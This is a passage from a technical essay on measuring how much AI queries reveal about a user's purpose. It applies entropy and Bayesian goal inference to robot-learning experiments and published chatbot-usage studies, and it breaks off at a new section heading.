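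Such a system can arguably learn an operator's goal, because mutual information is a relation between variables and doesn't require anyone to understand them. Suppose the system sorts queries into two clusters because this helps it predict the next query, and the clusters happen to match medicines and industrial uses. Its internal state then carries 1 bit about the operator's purpose. The system could treat the two groups of operators differently, and anyone who examined its state and knew what the clusters meant could identify the purpose. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits also concerns mutual information between a system's outputs and human judgement, which could exist even if the system had no concept of a judge.

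The other answer is that it can't, because learning a goal means coming to believe something about what a person wants. A thermometer's reading depends on whether the patient has a fever, but we wouldn't say the thermometer has learned that the patient is ill. On the belief-based account, the flow is a change in b(x), the probability the observer gives to the true goal. If the observer has no such probability, the flow is undefined rather than zero. Using a goal to flatter or deceive someone also probably requires more than a cluster label, since the system would need some idea of how that person would react.

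I think both answers are right about different risks.

The first matters if someone may later read the system's logs or internal state, or pass them to another system that has information about people. The information is then available whether or not the molecule designer could interpret it, so the population prior is appropriate. The second matters for what the molecule designer might do by itself. To make a claim about that, a developer has to examine the system's internal state as well as the queries. By the data-processing inequality, that state can't carry more information about the purpose than everything the system received, but it may carry much less.

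## Experiments in which the list of goals is fixed in advance

Robotics researchers have built systems that do hold explicit probabilities for what a person wants. An experimenter writes a list of possible goals, and the system works out from the person's behaviour how likely each one is. The calculation is Bayes' theorem with goals as the hypotheses:

p(g|a) = p(a|g) · p(g) / Σ p(a|h) · p(h), summed over the listed goals h

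Here a is the behaviour, and p(a|g) is the probability of that behaviour if the person has goal g. This probability usually comes from the Boltzmann model of behaviour with random error. In 2007 Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe called this kind of reasoning inverse planning, since the observer works backward from a plan to its purpose.

Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1, but it also discards how well the best goal explains the behaviour. If two equally likely goals give the behaviour probabilities of 0.9 and 0.09, the observer puts 91% on the first goal. The observer would still put 91% on it if the probabilities were 0.0009 and 0.00009, even though the behaviour would then be very unlikely under either goal. The formula only compares the listed goals, so an observer using it can't reject the whole list.

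### Correcting a robot about something it cannot represent

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied what happens when the true goal is missing. Their robot arm carries a cup and learns from people who push it. It represents what people want as a set of weights on features, such as the cup's distance from the table. After a push, the standard method changes the weights in proportion to how much the push changed the features:

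new weights = old weights − α · (features after the push − features before it)

where α sets the speed of learning. In one example, a woman pushes the arm because she wants it to stay farther away from her. The arm has no feature for distance from people. But her push also happens to change the cup's distance from the table, so the arm learns to move closer to the table.

Bobu and colleagues wanted the arm to notice when nothing on its list explained a push. Their method assumes that people don't waste effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push down, so a push that goes mostly sideways was probably about something else. The arm finds u\*, the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows, and compares it with the actual push u:

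β̂ = k / ( 2 · (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²) )

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. A high β̂ means that the push was an efficient way to change a known feature. For example, suppose the arm knows only about height, and only downward force changes the height. A push of 3 units down and 1 sideways has a squared size of 10, compared with 9 for the gentlest equivalent, so the difference is 1. With 4 units sideways instead, the difference is 16 and β̂ is sixteen times smaller. The arm then converts β̂ into a probability that the push concerned something on its list, and a low probability shrinks the change to the weights.

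To test the estimate, β̂, the researchers asked 12 people to correct the arm once while it carried a cup. They told each person whether to correct the distance from the table, the distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. Afterward they ran the calculation as if the arm's model included only some of these features, so the same push could count as a correction of a feature that was included or one that was left out. β̂ was significantly higher when the feature was included (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017) and close to zero when it wasn't. This is a difference between averages, and some corrections of included features were also inefficient.

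The researchers then ran a user study with another 12 people, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. Each person corrected an arm that used the standard method and an arm that used the cautious method, in random order and without knowing how either worked. In two of the four tasks, the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the arm's model included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. The researchers measured regret, which is how far the features of the arm's path were from those of the desired path, and how much the weights fluctuated during learning.

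| | Feature on the arm's list | Feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with the cautious method (p = 0.001) |
| Wandering of the weights | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Lower with the cautious method (p = 0.0025) |

In a survey, participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious method (p = 0.0046). They didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because the method only avoids learning a false goal and doesn't learn the missing one.

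The researchers could score all this because they had shown every participant which path to teach, whereas an analyst who studies real operators has no known correct answer to score against.

### When the belief sharpens on the wrong goal

Two years later, the same group extended the method to full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), each goal is a set of weights on three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. Each weight can be 0, ½ or 1, and only their proportions matter, so the list has 19 different goals. The arm starts with equal probability on all 171 combinations of these goals with nine levels of β, which range from nearly random behaviour to nearly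 perfect.

When 12 people demonstrated how to keep a coffee cup away from the laptop, the arm inferred the right goal with high confidence from ten of the demonstrations. When they demonstrated how to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal that was not on the list, the arm's belief spread almost evenly over the 19 goals at the lowest levels of β. At β = 0 the predicted behaviour is equally random for every goal, so the demonstration gives no evidence for one goal over another.

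Even in this successful case, the total entropy alone could be misleading. The 171 combinations start with 7.4 bits of entropy. If all the probability moves to a single level of β and stays even across the goals, the entropy falls to 4.2 bits. The arm has then gained 3.2 bits of information about how badly its list fits, and none about which listed goal the person has.

The method failed when the starting position changed. People again tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, but some of their paths now also stayed well away from the laptop. From one such path, the arm inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people took a shorter path past the laptop, and their demonstrations produced the flat, low-confidence belief that the method is supposed to give. When all 12 demonstrations were combined, the arm's confidence was low, although the laptop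 goal was still slightly more probable than the others.

The same thing can happen with the molecule designer. Suppose an analyst lists a medicine and an industrial use as the possible goals, each with probability 1/2, but the operator wants a pesticide. Molecules that block an enzyme are useful for both medicines and pesticides. The analyst assumes that a query about blocking an enzyme has probability 3/4 if the goal is a medicine and 1/4 if it is an industrial use. The operator sends only such queries.

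| Enzyme queries so far | Probability of a medicine | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.04 |

After five queries the entropy has fallen by 0.96 bits, but the system now assigns nearly all the probability to a goal the operator doesn't have. An analyst who treats the fall in entropy as learning would wrongly conclude that the system has almost fully identified the operator's purpose. The belief-based measures from the previous section would prevent this error, but they need the true goal as an input, and here the true goal isn't on the list.

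The queries reveal that the operator wants to block an enzyme, but this is only a step toward the operator's purpose.

More data helps only if it is varied. In the robot experiment, the people who passed close to the laptop provided the evidence that the others were not trying to protect it. A thousand more enzyme queries would only make the molecule designer more certain. A longer list of goals can also make a missing goal harder to detect because, as Bobu and colleagues point out, a rich enough list may always contain some goal that explains the behaviour well. The arm's model would then treat the effect of the missing goal as slight noise.

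### Wrong assumptions about what people could have done

The observer's belief can also be wrong when the true goal is on the list. To calculate p(a|g), the observer needs to know what else the person could have done, because a choice is evidence about the goal only in comparison with the alternatives. In leakage analysis, these alternatives are the columns of the channel.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the shelf also held a cheaper bag with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

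To measure the effect of such mistakes, Freedman and colleagues simulated people crossing four grids that contained lava. Each simulated person gave the best demonstration from a random set of options, while the robot assumed the person had chosen from a different set. The robot started with a uniform prior over a set of reward functions that included the true one. For each type of mistake, the researchers tested 24 pairs of option sets and compared the robot's belief with the belief it would have reached using the real set.

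In some trials, the robot assumed the person had only some of their real options, and both the assumed and real sets included the best demonstration. The robot's entropy was then 0.256 too low on average, which means it was overconfident. When the robot assumed extra options instead, its entropy was too high by the same amount, because swapping the two sets turns one mistake into the other. Freedman and colleagues proved that under this kind of symmetry the average harm to the robot's performance is zero, so a mistaken assumption sometimes helps.

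Mean regret was 2.059 when each set had options that the other lacked and only the robot's set included the best one, compared with 0.228 when the robot's set contained all the person's options plus some better ones. The median was zero for every type of mistake, so a few cases with very high regret account for the high mean. The highest regret was 24.7.

These disasters happen when the person's best available option is the worst one in the set the robot assumes they chose from. In one example, the person has two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumes that shorter routes with less lava were available, so it infers that the person wants to walk a long way through lava, which is the opposite of the truth.

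Operators of an AI system often don't know everything it can do. A chemist who doesn't realise the molecule designer can search for antimalarials may instead ask for something that blocks an enzyme. An analyst who assumes the chemist knew about the antimalarial search would count the vaguer query as evidence that malaria isn't the goal. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since this makes the worst type of mistake less likely. They based this mostly on random sets of options, not on real human oversights.

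Even with the right options, the observer can be wrong about how people choose among them. Hong and colleagues proved that small errors of this sort can in principle ruin the inference. In their example, a person picks a number from 0 to 1. The unknown reward parameter is also between 0 and 1, and a high value makes high numbers attractive. But if the parameter is close to 0, the person is a billion times more likely than the observer thinks to pick numbers in a tiny interval around 1. The true parameter is near 0 and the person picks 1, so the observer infers a parameter near 1, and the error is as large as it could be.

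Real mistakes in modeling the human were much less harmful. In a lunar-landing experiment, an observer chose among 32 possible positions for the landing pad after watching a policy that imitated ten human players. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position shrank steadily as the observer's model came closer to the players' real behavior. In grid worlds with 64 candidate rewards and simulated biases, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the model.

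These experiments are more reassuring than the guarantee that goes with them. When people misjudge how likely their moves are to go astray, the guarantee limits the error in the model of their behaviour to the size of that misjudgement times 2 · |A| · R / (1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions, R the largest reward and γ the discount factor. For the grids, which have five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the multiplier is 75,000.

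### Hiding a secret that the experimenter has listed

Planning researchers have studied the opposite problem, in which an agent tries to stop an observer from inferring a secret. They call a system opaque if an observer stays uncertain about the secret. *Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes* (Shi, Bu and Fu, 2024) measures opacity by the conditional entropy of the secret given the observations. A Markov decision process is a model in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state.

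Shi and colleagues tried two secrets with a simulated robot that moves around a six-by-six grid for ten steps. Four sensors cover different areas, and each detects the robot with probability 0.9 when it is in range. The observer sees the sensor readings and knows the robot's policy, consistent with the worst-case view taken in leakage analysis. The robot must also earn a total reward of at least 0.3 by visiting goal squares, so it can't spend all its time confusing the observer.

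| Secret | Possible values | Entropy before (bits) | Entropy after (bits) | Leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot ends on a marked square | 2 | At most 1 | 0.930 | At most 0.07 |
| Which corner the robot started from | 4 | 2 | 0.329 | 1.67 |

The robot hid its final position well by wandering between the sensors' areas. It couldn't do much to hide its starting corner, because different corners produce different sensor readings.

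For the final position, however, the conditional entropy can be misleading, because a low value may reflect a predictable secret rather than a large leak. Shi and colleagues compare their method with one that simply makes the robot's movements more random, which leaves less than 0.4 bits of uncertainty and so seems much less private. But if a robot ends on a marked square only 5% of the time, there are only 0.29 bits of uncertainty even when the observer sees nothing. We would need the entropy before observation to distinguish a predictable secret from a large leak. The starting corner doesn't have this problem, since its prior is fixed.

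A robot can raise its conditional entropy by choosing to end on a marked square about half of the time, but people can't easily vary their goals to stay unpredictable. For example, a chemist who wants a medicine can disguise their queries, but can't easily make themselves want a dye half of the time.

Shi and colleagues' secrets also avoid most of the difficulties with goals. The robot is always on exactly one square, and everyone agrees on where the squares are. The list of possible values is complete as long as the experimenter includes every square.

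### The catch-all

Adding a catch-all value of the secret, which stands for every goal not on the list, makes the values cover every case, as the formulas require. But Bayes' theorem needs a p(a|g) for every value, so the analyst must also specify how people behave when they have a goal that nobody has thought of.

In this version of the pesticide maker example, the analyst gives "something else" a prior of 10% and each of the two listed purposes 45%. The table shows the analyst's beliefs after the same five enzyme queries, under different assumptions about that catch-all.

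| Assumed chance of an enzyme query under "something else" | Probability of a medicine | Probability of "something else" |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| 1/2 | 96.8% | 2.8% |
| 9/10 | 64.2% | 35.5% |

The analyst might choose 1/2 because it treats the two kinds of query equally. With this assumption, the five queries lower the probability of the catch-all from 10% to 2.8%, even though it is the true answer. They would raise it only if the assumed chance were above about 65%. No number of enzyme queries can make the catch-all more probable than a medicine unless the analyst assumes that people with unlisted goals ask about enzymes even more often than people who want medicines. There seems to be little reason to assume this without already suspecting pesticides.

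The robot arm's designers had to make the same choice. For demonstrations, the lowest levels of β serve as a catch-all, under which all possible paths (in practice, a sample of 1,500) are about equally likely. For pushes, Bobu and colleagues assumed that an unexplained push changes the known features by a random amount, following a bell curve centred on the arm's current path. An extremely wide curve spreads its probability so thinly that no particular push is likely, while an extremely narrow one makes only tiny changes likely. In both cases the arm never favours the catch-all, and it learns from every push as if its list were complete.

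The researchers had no automatic way to set the width. They set it using the recorded pushes, for which they knew what each person had been told to correct. An analyst could do something similar with queries by removing a known purpose from the list and checking whether the catch-all picks up the operators who have that purpose. This test is useful, but it covers only goals that somebody thought of.

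A catch-all can also receive a high probability when a person's goal is on the list but they behave unexpectedly. The arm's formula for closeness to the table rewards moving the cup down at once and keeping it there. Most people lowered it gradually because that felt more natural, so the arm couldn't clearly identify what they wanted from a single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of behaviour. A high probability on "something else" may therefore mean only that a chemist whose goal is on the list writes unusual queries.

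Even when the catch-all works, the leakage figure can mislead. Suppose the queries lead the system to assign probability 1 to the catch-all, meaning that the operator wants neither a medicine nor an industrial product. The entropy falls from 1.37 bits to zero, just as it would if the system had identified the goal, but the system has only ruled out two possibilities. An analyst should therefore report the probability of the catch-all separately from the entropy.

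Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could switch to a richer set of goals when its confidence is low. A language model can now read the queries and propose additional goals in words, so the list doesn't have to be complete from the start. But a goal written to fit five queries will fit them well whether or not the operator has it. The analyst should give it only the prior probability it would have had before the queries arrived, and subtract that probability from the catch-all.

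The analyst also has to use the new list to calculate the entropy before the queries. Suppose a model divides the 10% catch-all into eight equally likely goals that the queries don't distinguish. This adds 0.1 · log₂ 8, or 0.3 bits, to the average entropy after the queries. If the analyst doesn't add the same 0.3 bits to the entropy before the queries, the reported leakage will be 0.3 bits too low.

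## What records of AI use say about the distribution of purposes

The designers of the robot arm had to invent a list of goals and a probability for each one. An analyst who studies chatbots can take both from published data, because AI companies and outside researchers have sorted more than a million real conversations into categories and reported the share in each. For leakage analysis, the categories serve as the hypothesis space and the shares as a measured prior.

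### Three, seven, 24 and 333 classes

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. They picked one user message from each conversation and had a language model classify it, so that no person had to read it. Their simplest classification has three intents. In an Asking message, the user wants information or advice. In a Doing message, the user wants the system to produce something, such as an email or a piece of code. Expressing covers messages in which the user wants neither. The shares were 49%, 40% and 11%, so the entropy is

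0.49 · log₂(1/0.49) + 0.40 · log₂(1/0.40) + 0.11 · log₂(1/0.11) = 0.50 + 0.53 + 0.35 = 1.38 bits

Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages into 24 categories in seven topic groups, and into 332 work activities from a US survey of job characteristics, with an extra option for ambiguous messages. The entropy of a distribution over n classes is at most log₂ n.

| Classification | Ceiling (bits) | Entropy (bits) |
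|---|---|---|
| 3 intents | 1.58 | 1.38 |
| 7 topic groups | 2.81 | 2.3 to 2.5 |
| 24 categories | 4.58 | 3.1 to 4.3 |
| 333 work activities | 8.38 | At least 2.9 |

The seven-way figure uses the shares from mid-2025. Practical Guidance made up about 29% of messages, Writing and Seeking Information 24% each, Multimedia 7% and Technical Help 5%. Self-Expression and a group for everything else together made up the remaining 11% or so. The entropy is 2.34 bits if one of these two groups has nearly all of the 11%, and 2.45 bits if they split it equally.

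The 24 categories subdivide the seven groups, so by the chain rule their entropy is the entropy of the seven groups plus the average uncertainty within a group. The divisions that Chatterji and colleagues report within Practical Guidance, Writing and Technical Help add at least 0.7 bits, and splitting every group evenly would add 1.9 bits. For the work activities, the minimum entropy comes from a coarser version with 41 general activities, in which the seven most common account for 76.9% of messages.

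An analyst can therefore describe the same messages with a prior that has 1.38 bits of uncertainty or one that has several times as much. The analyst can use the measured shares to estimate how probable each class is, but not to decide which classification to use.

### Labels are guesses from the text

These classes often describe what the user intends, but Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that they never observe the true intention. They interpret each label as the best guess a person would make from the same text.

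This creates a problem for using the labels as the secret. The classifier assigned each label from a message and up to ten earlier ones, all of which ChatGPT had also received. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same text, an observer who has that text can run the classifier and learn the label exactly. The leakage about the three-way label is then the full 1.38 bits, however well or poorly people's messages reveal what they want. The label is a summary of the query, so it leaks completely for the same reason the query's own text does.

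To check the classifier, Chatterji and colleagues had staff label 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Classification | Model and human majority | Between pairs of humans |
|---|---|---|
| Work or not | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 3 intents | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 7 topic groups | 0.56 | 0.47 |

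The model agreed with the majority more closely than the humans agreed with one another. This is partly because a majority vote smooths out individual quirks, so the result doesn't show that the model understands users better than people do. The comparison also measures only agreement between guesses, since nobody asked the people who wrote the messages what they wanted.

Labellers agree less as the list of labels gets longer. For the 332 work activities, two people who labelled 100 messages had a kappa below 0.4. For example, if a user wants a fictional short story, one labeller might choose "Develop news, entertainment, or artistic content" and another "Write material for artistic or commercial purposes". Both are right, because the activities don't exclude each other, but the official hierarchy puts them under different general activities. Some of the extra entropy of a long list may therefore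 come from arbitrary choices between labels that mean nearly the same thing. A classifier that picked labels at random would reach the maximum of 8.38 bits regardless of what people wanted.

The lists cover every case because each has a catch-all. But the instructions for the 24-way classifier say that the "other" category "should be pretty rare", so a low share for "other" is weak evidence that the list is complete. The work-activity list has only an "ambiguous" option, which labellers in practice chose when the user had only greeted the system or sent nothing. A clear purpose that isn't on the list would probably be labelled as the nearest activity that is.

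The sample also omits some of the people whose goals matter most in a privacy analysis. Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations, users who had opted out of model training, and banned accounts. People are more likely to delete a conversation if they want to keep its purpose secret. The researchers also grouped general work activities with messages from fewer than 100 users under the label "Suppressed", which protects those users but removes rare purposes from the published prior.

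### What one merger does

A smaller record shows more exactly how much the distribution of purposes depends on a single boundary between categories. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang et al., 2026) was designed to test assistants that offer help before anyone asks. Tang and colleagues recorded the screens of volunteers, mostly students, for more than 500 hours. They found 7,222 episodes in which someone used a language model and sorted them by intention into 16 categories.

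The most common purpose was Information Lookup, with 2,535 episodes (35.1%), followed by Knowledge Q&A with 1,475 (20.4%), Data Analysis with 662 and Coding/Programming with 630. The least common were Functional Testing, with two episodes, and Error Correction, with one. The Shannon entropy of the distribution is 2.89 bits. Its min-entropy is 1.51 bits, calculated as log₂(1/largest share).

Looking up information and asking a knowledge question are not obviously different purposes. The ChatGPT classifier makes a similar distinction. Its instructions list "What is regenerative agriculture?" as an example of seeking specific information and "How do black holes work?" as an example of tutoring, which belongs to Practical Guidance. When the model's topic group differed from the human majority's, the mismatch was most often between seeking information and Practical Guidance.

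Suppose an analyst merges the two largest of Tang and colleagues' categories. If the queries reveal the category completely, mutual information equals the Shannon entropy, min-entropy leakage equals the min-entropy, and maximal leakage equals the logarithm of the number of categories.

| List | Mutual information (bits) | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Maximal leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 categories | 2.89 | 1.51 | 4.00 |
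| Two largest merged | 2.36 | 0.85 | 3.91 |
| Two rarest merged | 2.89 | 1.51 | 3.91 |

The merged category contains 4,010 of the 7,222 episodes, so an observer who has seen no query can guess an episode's category correctly 56% of the time, up from 35% before the merge. Min-entropy leakage falls by 44% and mutual information by 18%. Maximal leakage, which ignores how common each category is, falls by only 0.09 bits. It would fall by the same amount if the analyst merged the two rarest categories, which together contain three episodes.

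### Purposes the fixed lists left out

A fixed list can also lack a category for something many people do. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) looked for such gaps. Their study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, has the same title as the OpenAI one. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations, after a program had removed names and contact details.

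They first classified the conversations with OpenAI's 24 categories, then grouped them again without preset categories. For the second grouping, they converted the opening exchanges of each conversation into a vector, so that conversations about similar things had similar vectors, and sorted each country's conversations into 500 small clusters. They merged similar clusters until each country had between 36 and 53 topics. They used language models to draft and check a name for each topic, then reviewed the names by hand.

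| Topic found by clustering | Where it was prominent | Closest of the 24 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money online | India (5.7%), Pakistan (5.9%) | None |
| Religious questions | Nigeria, Pakistan | None |
| Current affairs | Nigeria (7.0%) | Specific information |
| Urdu–English translation | Pakistan (7.2%) | Translation |
| Health and wellness | India (8.0%), Brazil (9.2%) | Health, fitness, beauty or self-care |
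| Self-reflection | Brazil (5.5%) | Relationships and personal reflection |

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella write that the OpenAI taxonomy folds uses like these into generic categories. For the last three rows, this is true mainly of the seven groups, which put translation under Writing and health under Practical Guidance. The 24 categories do include health, translation and personal reflection. Earning money online and religion are clearer omissions. One of the classifier's examples of a request for an argument or summary is "Summarize the Book of Matthew", so a person preparing a sermon could end up in the same category as a student who wants a summary of the theory of relativity.

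The omission could severely affect the analysis of leakage about religion, because an analyst could report the full entropy of the 24 categories and still have no figure for how much a user's messages reveal about their faith.

Clustering also involves arbitrary choices. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella aimed for about 50 topics per country and chose where to stop merging clusters by looking for natural breaks in a diagram of the mergers. Brazil ended up with 36 topics and Pakistan with 53, which gives ceilings of 5.17 and 5.73 bits. This difference does not show that Pakistani users have more varied purposes. The clusters also leave out between 5% and 9% of conversations in each country, typically ones that were very short, off-topic, multilingual or full of code.

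To compare countries, the researchers grouped the topics into ten themes by matching keywords in the topic names. A name could match more than one theme, so the themes overlap and an analyst can't compute an entropy from their shares. The shares of single themes still show how much the prior depends on where people live. Finance and earning accounted for 17.7% of conversations in India and 3.3% in Nigeria. An observer who knows the user's country gains 2.5 bits in India and 4.9 bits in Nigeria from a query that reveals its purpose falls under this theme.

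These differences may reflect the people sampled as much as their countries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited the participants through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks, which may well explain some of the interest in earning money online. Men outnumbered women by more than three to one in the Indian sample, while women were the majority in the Brazilian one. A few heavy users also supplied a large share of the data. The average participant had 162 conversations, but half had 60 or fewer. Because heavy users count for more, a prior based on conversations describes the next conversation better than it describes the next person.

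The study also tested OpenAI's three intents, with less success. One researcher labelled 194 conversations by hand, and the classifier's agreement with those labels had a kappa of 0.55. The classifier found 78% of the conversations the researcher labelled Expressing, but the researcher agreed with only 35% of its Expressing labels. By the end of the period, the classifier put roughly a fifth of conversations in this class. If the error rates from the hand-labelled sample applied, the true share would be 0.20 · 0.35 / 0.78, or about 9%, and the uncertainty about whether a conversation is expressive would be 0.44 bits instead of 0.72.

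These errors have a cause that better software may not remove. A researcher read 100 conversations from each country that the classifier had labelled Expressing, and nearly all of them also contained a request. One user listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. Another had paid an online seller who stopped replying, and asked what to do. Such users are expressing and asking at once, so a classification that allows only one intent has to discard part of what they want. (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also defined Expressing differently from OpenAI, as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, so the shares in the two studies aren't strictly comparable.)

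### The prior moves

Even a good prior goes out of date. Chatterji and colleagues tracked the topic groups over a year.

| Topic group | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking Information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical Help | 12% | 5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% |
| Self-Expression and other | 7% | 11% |

In July 2024 the best guess about a message's purpose was writing, and a year later it was practical guidance. A query that revealed only that the user was seeking information would have conveyed 2.84 bits in July 2024 and 2.06 bits a year later. If an analyst had still been using the old shares as a prior by then, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the new shares would have been about 0.18 bits.

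Whether users' purposes became more or less predictable depends on which classification the analyst chooses. Messages spread more evenly across seven topic groups, which raised the entropy of that classification from about 2.2 bits to about 2.4. Over nearly the same period, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%, which lowered the entropy of the split between work and non-work messages from 1.00 bits to 0.84.

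The prior also moved among existing users. Chatterji and colleagues found that each group of users who had signed up at the same time shifted toward personal use, so the arrival of new users was not the main reason for the decline in work messages. In the donated histories, 449 people had records long enough to compare their first three active months with their last three. The share of their conversations that the classifier labelled Expressing rose by 13.7 percentage points, and it rose for 81% of these people. The classifier's errors make the size of this change doubtful, but the direction was the same in all four countries.

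Product changes explain some of these shifts. The share of Multimedia messages jumped in April 2025, after ChatGPT gained new image-generation features, and stayed higher afterward. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that Technical Help may have declined because programmers had moved to coding tools outside ChatGPT. People probably already wanted pictures in 2024 and still wanted code in 2025, but the distribution of purposes they brought to ChatGPT changed. An observer of ChatGPT's queries needs that distribution.

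Roy Chowdhury and Garimella offer two explanations for the growth of expressive conversations. Users may have learned that they get better answers when they describe their circumstances, or newer and more conversational models may have led them to share more. Researchers can separate the two explanations with an experiment, but not with the donated histories, because the models and the users changed at the same time.

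### When the system changes what people want from it

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, ran such an experiment on Agnes AI, a chatbot platform based in Singapore. In December 2025 the platform randomly assigned 9,586 new users to one of two personas for 18 days. One was warm, empathetic and engaging, while the other was concise, neutral and focused on the task. Both personas used the same model and differed only in the written instructions that shaped the model's manner.

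Li and colleagues classified each user message as Task Execution, Socialization or Knowledge Exploration, and excluded messages without real content, such as a lone question mark. They scored each user's mix from 0 to 1 by dividing its entropy by the entropy of an even three-way split. The average score was 0.269, which is 0.43 bits. The warmer persona raised the average by 5.8%, and the increase was similar, at 4.8%, when the researchers counted the empty messages as a fourth class.

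The effect is small in absolute terms, about 0.02 bits per user, and it may not reflect any change in what people want. The warmer persona led users to exchange 24.2% more messages, and measured entropy tends to rise with sample size, as it did for passwords. A user who is equally likely to socialise or set a task has a true entropy of 1 bit, but the measured entropy averages 0.5 bits over two messages and 0.69 over three. A persona that only kept people talking would therefore appear to make their purposes more varied.

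The results for the first session give some evidence against this explanation. Among users who opened with a social message, the warmer persona increased the number of exchanges by 16.0% and the entropy by 9.2%. Among those who opened with a question, it increased exchanges by 15.9%, but the entropy barely changed. So more exchanges don't automatically increase the entropy. However, neither group's entropy effect differed significantly from the effect among users who opened with a task, so the difference between the first two groups may be partly due to chance.

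The opening messages of later sessions are more convincing evidence, because longer conversations can't inflate a count of how sessions began. The two groups opened their first sessions with nearly the same mix of purposes, as expected, since users wrote those messages before the assigned persona had replied. In later sessions, the warmer persona increased the number that opened with a social message by 49.4% and the number that opened with a task by 12.2%, while the increase for questions was not statistically significant. Company therefore made up a larger share of what users returned to the warmer persona for.

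Classification errors probably don't explain the effects either. Two assistants labelled 1,600 first sessions without knowing which persona the user had seen or how the software had classified the session. The software disagreed with the final human label in 16.3% of warm-persona sessions and 16.0% of neutral-persona sessions.

In this experiment, the distribution of purposes depended partly on a few paragraphs of instructions to the chatbot, though developers who measure leakage usually treat it as a fact about the users. If a developer makes a system friendlier and the measured leakage rises, there are at least three possible reasons: each message may reveal more about its purpose, users may send more messages, or their purposes may have become more varied. To tell these apart, the developer would need to estimate the prior over purposes again under the new design. A prior estimated from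 one chatbot may also be wrong for another with a different manner, even if the same people use both.

The molecule designer has no persona in this sense, but its answers could have a similar effect. If it is much better at finding dyes than medicines, chemists who want dyes will come back more often, and the next version of the prior will give more weight to dyes.

### Requests and the ends behind them

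All these records label requests, and a task label usually doesn't identify the user's purpose. The instructions for OpenAI's work classifier give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of a message that is probably part of work. The message also fits the labels for Doing and for editing text. None of these labels shows whether the writer wants an apology, a transfer or a colleague's dismissal, which an employer who saw the message might most want to know.

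The entropy of the labels therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower bound on the leakage about ends. If every operator of the molecule designer asks for a cheaper synthesis, the label has zero entropy, but the structures in their queries can still leak 1 bit about whether they are making medicines. If all the operators are making medicines and their messages divide into Asking, Doing and Expressing in the same proportions as on ChatGPT, the label has 1.38 bits of entropy, but there is nothing to learn about whether the product is a medicine.

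A single purpose can also produce many labels. A student writing a thesis may ask for an explanation on Monday, have a paragraph edited on Tuesday and complain about a supervisor on Wednesday. Chatterji and colleagues sampled one message from each conversation, which works well for measuring how often people make each kind of request but could count the student's one purpose as up to three. The entropy that Li and colleagues measured has the same problem, since a user's score may rise because they have acquired a new purpose or because they have found another way to pursue the old one.

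Agnes AI comes closer than most systems to having a field for the user's goal. Its logs attach a goal identifier to every file it produces, and files made for the same recorded goal share one. But the platform, not the user, assigned these identifiers, and they seem to record individual requests, since the average user had 2.35 goals for 2.68 files, little more than one file per goal. Someone who orders invitations, a seating plan and a slideshow for one wedding could easily have three goals in the log.

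Whole conversations sometimes reveal more than their labels do. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe a Brazilian user in the donated histories who pasted in a verse of scripture, asked for an explanation, and then described a religious role they were preparing for and a health condition that was making it hard to fulfil. A classifier given only the first sentence would record a request for an explanation, but the whole conversation makes information about the user's faith, health and ambitions available to both a human reader and the system.

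Nobody has counted how often this happens. The researcher who read the 400 expressive conversations worked alone, looking for recurring patterns without estimating how common they were. The researcher also couldn't tell when a user had left out the real reason for a request or made one up. To measure how well messages reveal goals, an analyst needs a record of what people wanted that doesn't come from the messages, for example from asking them before they start to type.

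## How studies of query privacy have defined and scored a user's purpose

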